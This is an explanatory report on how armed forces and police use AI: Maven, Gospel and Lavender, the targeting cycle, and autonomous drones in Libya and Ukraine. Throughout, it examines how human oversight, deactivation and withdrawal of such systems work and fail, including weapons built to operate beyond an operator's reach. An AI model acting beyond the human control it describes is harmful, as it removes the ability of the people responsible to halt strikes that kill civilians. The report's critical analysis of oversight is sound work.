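# Military and police use of AI: oversight, halting deployed systems, and the debate over autonomous weapons

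## What is meant by military and police AI, and by overseeing and halting it?

Military and police AI is software that helps armed forces and police decide whom or what to act against. In some weapons, it also carries out the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines military AI more broadly. Its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* also includes cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Most arguments about oversight, though, concern the systems that affect who gets attacked.

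Police use AI mainly for face recognition and crime prediction. Live facial recognition software scans the faces of passers-by in real time and compares them with a watchlist, a set of face images of wanted people. A false alert occurs when the software matches a passer-by to someone else's image on the watchlist. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. In both cases the software produces a lead, and officers decide whether to stop, search or arrest anyone.

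### One strike, step by step

Military staffs plan attacks in a targeting cycle, which consists of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving it, attacking it and assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing it. To illustrate NATO's six phases, suppose that an air force wants to fly over part of the front, and that the enemy has a truck-mounted radar somewhere behind it.

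The commander first sets an aim within political limits, such as blinding the enemy's air defences in one sector. At this stage, NATO's governments approve sets of targets (air defences might be one), not individual radars.

Analysts then divide the air-defence network into its parts. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, uses such a network as an example and divides it into early-warning radars, missile sites, anti-aircraft guns, communications and airfields. The analysts locate the radar, work out what it contributes to the network and open a file on it. A validation board checks the file against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders limiting when troops may use force. The radar goes on a target list if it passes, and a nearby hospital goes on a no-strike list.

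In the third phase, specialists choose a weapon to use against the radar and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. The commander then approves a ranked list of targets, or cancels the strike if the expected harm is too great.

The attack comes only in the fifth phase. By now the truck may have moved, so the unit with the mission has to find it again, fix its position and track it while watching for civilians. NATO doctrine places the final approval to engage in this phase, just before the weapon's release, even though the commander approved the target earlier. In the last phase, assessment, staff establish whether the radar still works and whether to attack it again. The doctrine also calls for a mechanism to track civilian casualties.

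In real operations, the phases overlap. When a radar turns up unexpectedly, staff use a compressed process called dynamic targeting, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the file on a target may then hold less detail. Several people also contribute to the decision to use force. Blanchard and Bruun point out that force occurs during execution, but the decision to use it can originate in any earlier phase. An analyst who put a radar at the top of a target list shaped the outcome days before a pilot saw it.

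### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, suspects or actions and leaves the decision to a person. It can be used at almost any point in the cycle. In the radar strike, it might flag the truck in satellite images, rank it above other radars, suggest a munition, estimate how many civilians live nearby and, after the strike, compare pictures of the site. In 2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought that using it to set the overall goals was still more an aspiration than a practice, but they found reports of systems already nominating and ranking targets.

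Instead of sending a crew against this particular radar, the air force could launch a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until a target appears. If an operator on the ground watches the video and picks out the radar truck, a person has chosen the target. If the munition dives because its own sensors detect a signal that matches a stored description of that type of radar, it is working as an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who launched it chose a type of target, an area and a length of time, but nobody chose this specific truck.

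The stored description is called a target profile, and most of the legal worry about these weapons comes from their reliance on it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user cannot know in advance which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian truck for a radar will also attack it unless something intervenes. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if someone accepts it and acts on it, though people may do so too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

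The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, notes that a weapon can be autonomous without AI. It gives the example of landmines, which work by a simple trigger once armed. Even a sophisticated AI system is not an autonomous weapon if it only draws an operator's attention to objects on a screen.

Sometimes the same equipment fits both categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that any classification may have to depend on the particular use. That seems right, but it makes oversight harder, because an inventory of an army's equipment does not show how crews have set it.

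Official definitions of autonomous weapons overlap heavily but are not identical. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a UN expert group provisionally agreed on a definition in November 2024. States were still disputing the wording in 2026. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe that legal discussion has concentrated on autonomous weapons rather than decision-support systems, although the latter are involved in far more of the targeting process.

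### Where the person stands

People who write about these systems usually distinguish three roles for the human. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, so if they do nothing, the munition does not strike the radar. A person "on the loop" supervises and can veto an attack, so the munition strikes unless they stop it in time. A person "out of the loop" is absent after activation, so the munition strikes and no one is in a position to stop it.

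A weapon can count as autonomous even if a human supervises it. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes "operator-supervised" weapons in its definition of them. US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons without such supervision either. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a US requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

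According to the ICRC, operators now supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The military reasons for reducing this supervision are speed and communications. An enemy can cut the operator off by jamming the radio link, so a munition that can continue without the link is more useful.

The three positions describe who can act, but not how well they can do so. Someone who has five seconds and one line of text to decide whether to approve a strike may have less control than a supervisor who set narrow limits beforehand and has a clear picture of the area. Campaigners and many states therefore want the law to require "meaningful human control", meaning that a person understands, directs and can limit each use of force.

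### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, allows soldiers to attack people because they are enemy fighters. NATO doctrine lists enemy combatants, alongside submarines and ammunition depots, among the targets that will almost always be lawful. A soldier asleep in barracks is such a target. The main exception is anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, through surrender, wounds or sickness.

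Three rules then govern each attack. Distinction requires the attacker to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time, so a hotel can become one when troops move in and stop being one when they leave.

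Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is based on what the attacker knows or can reasonably foresee beforehand, so civilian deaths alone do not make an attack unlawful, and an attack can be unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody.

Attackers must take practical precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

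All three call for judgement, and governments disagree on some details. NATO's text presumes, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object is civilian. The United States entered a formal reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. In a submission to the UN, the ICRC held that these legal duties fall on the people who use a system, not on the system itself. It accepted that machines may perform technical tasks and that well-designed decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm.

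For the radar strike, this affects when the judgements are made. An aircrew and its commanders can judge a particular truck on a particular road at the time of the attack, but the user of the autonomous munition has to make the same judgements at launch. In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore assess every strike that anything in the whole area might trigger while the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is easier for a military radar, which remains a military objective from one hour to the next. It is harder for a pickup truck that soldiers have borrowed, because the truck's status can change and fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.

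Police work under a different rule, the law-enforcement standard. It comes from human rights law and allows force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only to protect life. Nobody is a lawful target because of their status. Police who find a murder suspect asleep must arrest the suspect, however certain they are of the identification. A perfect watchlist match could therefore never justify lethal force by itself, because it identifies a person but does not show what threat they pose at that moment.

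"Proportionate" also means different things in war and in policing. In war, the attacker weighs harm to civilians against military advantage, and the deaths of enemy fighters do not count as harm. In policing, officers first weigh the harm to the person they use force against.

Whether someone is a soldier or a police officer does not determine which standard applies. Soldiers who staff a checkpoint or face a riot may be enforcing the law, even during a war, and a weapon that is lawful against an enemy column may be unlawful in those situations.

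### Overseeing and halting

Oversight can come before an organisation adopts a system, while people are using it, or after it has contributed to harm. For new weapons, the chief legal check before adoption is the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to carry out. A police force might test a face-recognition system for errors before buying it. Oversight during use consists of the approvals and vetoes already described and limits on where and how long a system may run. Oversight after harm includes casualty tracking, investigations, discipline and trials.

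Each stage of oversight depends on the one before. An investigator trying to learn why a munition hit the wrong truck needs to know what the reviewers tested, which profile the operator loaded and who approved the launch. NATO doctrine therefore requires formal records of targeting decisions and legal advice, especially when staff develop the target and when the commander approves it. Even complete records may leave a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine contributes to a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

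Halting has two meanings that are easily confused. One is deactivation, which means stopping a particular weapon or operation already under way. For example, an operator might see a bus pull up beside the radar and order the munition to break off, or a police commander might switch off the cameras halfway through a face-recognition operation. Stopping the munition requires a working link, a weapon built to obey the order and enough time. If any of these is missing, the only remaining controls are the limits the user set before launch. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish such limits, on target type, duration and area, from real-time controls such as a kill switch. The ICRC wants a treaty to require timely intervention and deactivation and, where necessary, weapons that destroy or neutralise themselves.

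China supports a ban only on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service lists five features in China's definition of these, one of which is that nobody can terminate the weapon's operation. If a weapon must have all five to qualify, any weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the ban.

Withdrawal means taking a system out of an organisation's service, as when a defence ministry retires a munition or a city ends its police force's contract for face recognition. Ministers, police chiefs, legislators or courts decide on withdrawal based on the system's whole record, whereas an operator decides on deactivation based on what is happening at the time. Aborting one attack leaves every other munition of that type in service, and retiring the type does not stop a munition that is already in the air.

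## How do armed forces use AI to choose targets?

Most targeting software is used in the early phases of the cycle, when staff find possible targets, identify them and match them to weapons. The most public information is available about the US and Israel. The US military used its Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war on Iran, and Israel's military has used the tools Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Both militaries say a person still approves every strike. Critics say software now supplies targets so fast that this approval means little, and that more civilians die as a result.

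### From sensor to weapon

These systems draw on more surveillance data than people have time to review. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's images. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for Maven in 2024. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists satellites, drones, ground radar, intercepted signals and social media posts among Maven's inputs.

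The software then looks for objects or for people. To find objects, engineers train a computer-vision model on images in which people have already marked the trucks or launchers, until the model can mark them in new images. Finding people is harder because no camera can show that someone belongs to an armed group. The software has to infer membership from contacts, phone records and movements, and it expresses the result as a score.

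The next step is fusion, which puts all the detections on one map. A truck-shaped object in a drone video proves little by itself, but if another sensor picks up radar signals from the same spot, it is probably the radar truck the air force is looking for. Analysts used to do this by hand, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, recalled that analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analysing it.

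In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, the operator sees a yellow box around each object a model has detected. The operator can check the label and select the object as a target. The software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, and the operator compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The order to attack goes out from the same screen, where the operator also watches the result.

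Approval may become the only manual step in this chain. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that software from Palantir, the company behind Maven, can connect a sensor to a weapon as soon as a person approves the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval on a phone or tablet. This is still decision support, but a great deal then depends on how well that person judges the target.

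Armed forces have more recently added large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Analysts can use them to ask questions about the data in ordinary language, search documents and draft possible courses of action. A former technology chief of the Maven programme told Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* is the main history of the subject, that the models can also take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. One anonymous official estimated to Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Language models also create a new problem for reviewers, who must go back through thousands of detections to check a summary of them, rather than just looking inside a yellow box.

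### Maven, from 2017 to the war on Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, cites Manson's finding that US forces were using Maven's AI models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017.

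Software that detects vehicles cannot determine whether the people inside are fighters. An early example is the October 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven correctly detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

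The Maven Smart System, the map and screen described above, has since spread through the US armed forces. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

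The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop the system through a series of exercises described in CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in 2023 and 2024 a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the equivalent cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit, because it sets an exercise against a real war. A retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven said that staff had planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Economist. His figure is more modest but covers a broader task.

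The US attack on Iran struck a thousand targets in its first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Many sources repeat this total secondhand as a fact about AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), for instance, takes it from The Washington Post. The total does not isolate the software's contribution, because it also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were in position and how many targets staff had prepared in advance. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the count at 13,000 after one month, an average of a little over 400 a day after the first day.

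CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without losing rigour. But it gives figures only for speed, staffing and data volume, not for how often the yellow boxes are wrong. Without an error rate, nobody can tell whether 20 people made as few mistakes as 2,000. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up American targeting and argues that analysts must therefore know when to question a recommendation.

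### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military kept a "target bank", a list of precise locations that it could attack if war came. Before a target entered the bank, analysts had to confirm it with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, recalled that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza but got 100 a day with the AI system Gospel. The Washington Post reported these details in late 2024 after interviewing more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It found that the bank ran low early in the war and that the military used Gospel to refill it.

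Gospel proposes places to attack. It combines the output of hundreds of algorithms, one of which searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites press reports that Gospel's targets also included the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which were civilian structures that the military attacked to shock the population.

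Lavender scores people, and Human Rights Watch based its account of the method on a February 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The officer described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or a closely related tool, and which uses positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the algorithm data on people the military already believes to be militants, as positive examples, and unlabelled data on everyone else. The algorithm works out which traits are typical of the first group and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can frequent changes of phone or address. Officers then choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a possible target.

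This design has two weaknesses. First, the unlabelled group mixes civilians with undiscovered militants, so the algorithm has no confirmed civilians to learn from, and people displaced by war change phones and addresses, as militants do. Second, someone has to choose the threshold, and lowering it adds people who are less and less likely to be militants.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, brought the Lavender system to public attention. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand, found about 90 percent correct, and received approval to use its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target,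 mainly to confirm that it was a man.

If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, which peaked at 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. That is about one in 620 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so a system can misidentify a small share of a population and still list thousands of civilians. The true number could well have been higher. The officers said that when they ran short of targets they lowered the threshold, which added police and civil defence workers, and a check made at one threshold does not establish the error rate at a lower one. One source said the training data had also included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives".

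The officers said a tool named "Where's Daddy?" then tracked phones and alerted staff when a marked man entered his family home. They said the air force usually attacked him there with an unguided bomb. Two sources said the military accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The officers attributed many errors to phones that had changed hands, in which case the bomb killed the person now carrying the phone and his family.

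The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. According to a longer explanation, which the IDF (2024) last updated in October 2026, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case. The military also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target and that the tools make errors less likely.

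These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its rules, while the officers described what they did. A unit under pressure can skip an independent review that the rules require. The military's denial about prediction is harder to accept, because the Unit 8200 officer had spoken publicly of ranking people and setting a threshold, and of using machine learning to find "new terrorists".

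Later work has supported much of the +972 account and qualified some of it. The Washington Post's sources confirmed that Lavender scores people. They said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, cut this to one at the start of the war, and in some cases attacked with none. But they also said vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, so the 20-second check was not universal. They reported that senior commanders could not tell whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, though it could not document when or where any of the tools were used.

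Abraham and Szor's documentary *‘NAZA’* (2026) takes its name from the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza* (Overton, 2026) reports that it contains Israeli military testimony on AI targeting. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* notes that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. Abraham also wrote the 2024 article, so the film does not independently confirm it. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further than most and argue that Lavender violates humanitarian law, in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

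Comparable public detail on Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese targeting software is hard to find. Much of the attention in Ukraine has gone to drones. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike on a school in Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to Israel's military, told The Washington Post that Western armies must adopt AI to compete with rivals such as China, but his remark doesn't show what China has fielded.

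### Does faster targeting save civilians or kill more of them?

The number of civilians killed equals the number of strikes multiplied by the average number killed in each. Defenders of these systems usually talk about the average and critics about the number of strikes, and both can be right. If software halved the average but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

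Supporters of these systems argue that better information prevents mistakes. An analyst who no longer spends the day collecting data has more time to study it, and can see on one map where civilians are. The ICRC accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage". Even one of Abraham's sources, a senior officer who described his role as a rubber stamp, trusted a statistical system more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

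These benefits depend on whether a military uses the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more of them. In Gaza, the officers described constant pressure for more targets. The tools for protecting civilians were also flawed. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit estimated the share of people remaining in an area by counting phones near a cell tower and dividing by the normal population. A building at 25 percent occupancy or less got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. A building that normally housed 40 people could therefore qualify with ten still inside, and the count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died.

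Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the laws of war apply to each attack separately, so each strike can look defensible while the total is enormous. By 10 November 2023, the Israeli military had reported attacking 15,000 targets in 35 days. That was more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, and the daily rate was about three times as high.

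David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong it was because people had set the wrong rules, "not because the machines are malfunctioning". Ben Daniel's own evidence gives this some support. He cites a report that two days into the war Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to bomb anyway. A government willing to do that might have destroyed a great deal without AI. But the exchange also shows that a shortage of approved targets was limiting the army, and Gospel and Lavender removed that limit. Omand is right about the rules, but the software matters too, because a rule that permits 15 civilian deaths per junior militant does far more damage when there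 are 37,000 names to apply it to.

Some defenders of AI targeting argue that it shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. The war in Gaza had by then lasted 14 months. In Iran, the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month, yet nearly nine months into the war O'Connor found no conclusive victory in sight. Steven Feldstein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with winning. These two wars give Misztal's theory little support, though they don't disprove it, since they might have lasted even longer without AI.

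Somalia offers a rare before-and-after comparison. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts that Shabibi took from Airwars:

| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about two-thirds of the increase came from the larger number of strikes and the rest from more deaths per strike. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the figures do not show that it increased harm either. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where commanders no longer required near certainty before a strike.

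To separate the effects of the software from those of the rules, researchers would need a record of every strike showing whether a person or a program first proposed the target, what score it had, how long the review took, which rules applied and how many civilians staff expected to kill. They would also need an independent count of the dead. To assess accuracy, they could then compare AI-proposed and human-proposed targets attacked under the same rules. To study the software's effect on volume, they could compare units that received Maven early with similar units that received it late. Records of rejected targets would also help, because a reviewer who rejects almost nothing either has an excellent system or isn't properly checking its proposals. The Pentagon rarely discloses which of its strikes used AI, and the Israeli military has not given outsiders independent access to its systems.

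## Which weapons pick their own targets, and can they be stopped after launch?

For decades, navies have used weapons that pick their own targets, mostly guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. Newer autonomous weapons fly long distances and recognise objects on the ground. In July 2026, a Russian drone that Ukrainian investigators describe as fully autonomous killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators can stop a weapon like that after launch only if they have a working link to it, and armies often add autonomy because they expect the enemy to cut the link.

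### From ship guns to groups of drones

The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper are rapid-fire guns that protect ships from incoming missiles. The Phalanx also protects bases. Their radar measures an object's position, speed and direction, and a computer compares these with a stored description of a threat, roughly something small and fast heading for the ship. The crew decides when to turn on the gun's automatic mode and in which directions it must not fire. The gun then fires at whatever fits the description.

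These guns have caused little controversy. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, attributes this partly to the users being next to the weapon, where they know roughly where it will fire and can turn it off if the situation changes. The targets are also easy to define, because few other things in the sky move like a missile. Aircraft can still be mistaken for missiles, however, with deadly results. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet.

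Ukraine is now building a more mobile defence out of interceptor drones. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that one system automates 95 percent of the process of intercepting a Shahed, a type of long-range attack drone, and has passed tests in combat. The figure doesn't show how often interceptions succeed or whether the weapon is autonomous. If the remaining 5 percent includes the decision to attack, a person still chooses the target.

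Radar-seeking loitering munitions leave more of the targeting to the machine, because they search ground the user cannot see. The best known, the Israeli-made Harpy, matches radar signals against a stored library, within limits the user sets on target type, area and time. An enemy crew can often escape by switching off its radar. The munition detects only the radar signal, so it will dive even if civilians are beside the radar truck, and it may hit a friendly radar if both sides use the same model.

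Drones with image recognition come in two versions. In the more common one, a pilot watching the drone's video locks on to a target, such as a truck. The software then tracks that patch of the image for the last stretch of the flight, even if the radio fails. Because a person chose the truck, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, though it may be impossible to call off. In the other version, people set a destination and a category of target, such as military trucks, and the drone selects the target.

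Both versions make mistakes. A tracker can switch to a nearby object when smoke hides the target, and software that searches by category can mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. The enemy can also set out decoys for this software to find. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses this defence and the declining effect of jamming.

The two versions are hard to tell apart by their hardware. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) described wreckage with a camera, an image-recognition module and an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. The drone reportedly also had a direct radio link to Russia, so a pilot could have chosen its target. The drones in Zaporizhzhia a year later had the same type of processor but no antenna.

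Finally, some drones work in groups and share what they find, so one can spot a target and another can attack it. People typically set the area and the type of target, and the drones divide up the work. Each drone compares images or signals with a target profile, as it would if working alone, but also acts on the others' reports, so one false identification can send several drones to the wrong place. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (September 2025) relayed reports of the first such group in combat. Drones that decide only when and how to attack have less autonomy than drones that choose their targets. If a soldier had already picked the Russian position, the three drones were only coordinating their approach.

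### Libya, 2020

In 2021 many news outlets reported that a drone in Libya might have been the first to hunt people by itself. The claim came from two paragraphs in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The paragraphs describe a 2020 offensive in which the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish support, drove back General Khalifa Haftar's troops.

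The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The "or" leaves open which did so. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. That describes how the weapons were set up, not what any of them did in a particular attack.

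It is also unclear whether anyone died. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the experts implied that soldiers probably had. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, went further, saying the panel reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result. But in the panel's text those words come straight after a reference to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally describe the loss of those systems. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, also noted that the panel does not say for certain that such weapons killed people.

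The manufacturer, STM, has made conflicting statements about whether the Kargu can attack autonomously. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that STM said the drone used machine learning to select and engage targets and could fly in swarms of 20. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported that STM denied the drone could strike autonomously after the UN report came out. A company has reasons to exaggerate a product's abilities when selling it and to understate them in a scandal, so neither statement is strong evidence. The panel listed both the Kargu-2 and a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side, but nobody has shown that either attacked a person without an operator's choice.

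### Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

New Scientist published a more direct claim on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut. He said that on arrival they switched to "Terminator mode", in which they attacked any target they detected within a set area. Wilkins quotes him in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

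The evidence that the quadcopters killed anyone is indirect. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, so the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. This is plausible, but soldiers near a front line die from many causes. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualified the claim with "if confirmed".

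Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, because he wants to change Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting of people at the final stage. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies. One academic concluded that the test must have shown that drones fight better with humans in the loop, but the ban could equally explain why Ukraine did not repeat the test. Nobody has published a comparison with piloted drones.

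The best-documented case is the attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Russian operators programmed a Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model aeroplane, to fly to a particular petrol station. It navigated by comparing its camera view with stored images of the terrain. Close to the station, its software took over selecting the exact target, most likely propane tanks. But the drone failed to get round a nearby building, as The Insider also reported, and exploded against a wall. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

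People chose to attack the petrol station, a civilian site. The drone crashed on its way there and killed three people, whom its software had not mistaken for propane tanks. An accurate hit on the tanks might have killed more. Because the drone was autonomous, nobody could correct its course or call it off.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, so they cannot have been sharing targets by radio and were probably separate weapons that Russia had launched together. The minicomputer was not encrypted, so experts could read its terrain images and the code for recognising targets.

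Meduza also notes that the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The hardware is therefore well established, but the account of what the software did comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Ukraine did not make up the story to explain the deaths, because Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, had reported large-scale use of autonomous Molniyas in the city on 3 July, three days earlier.

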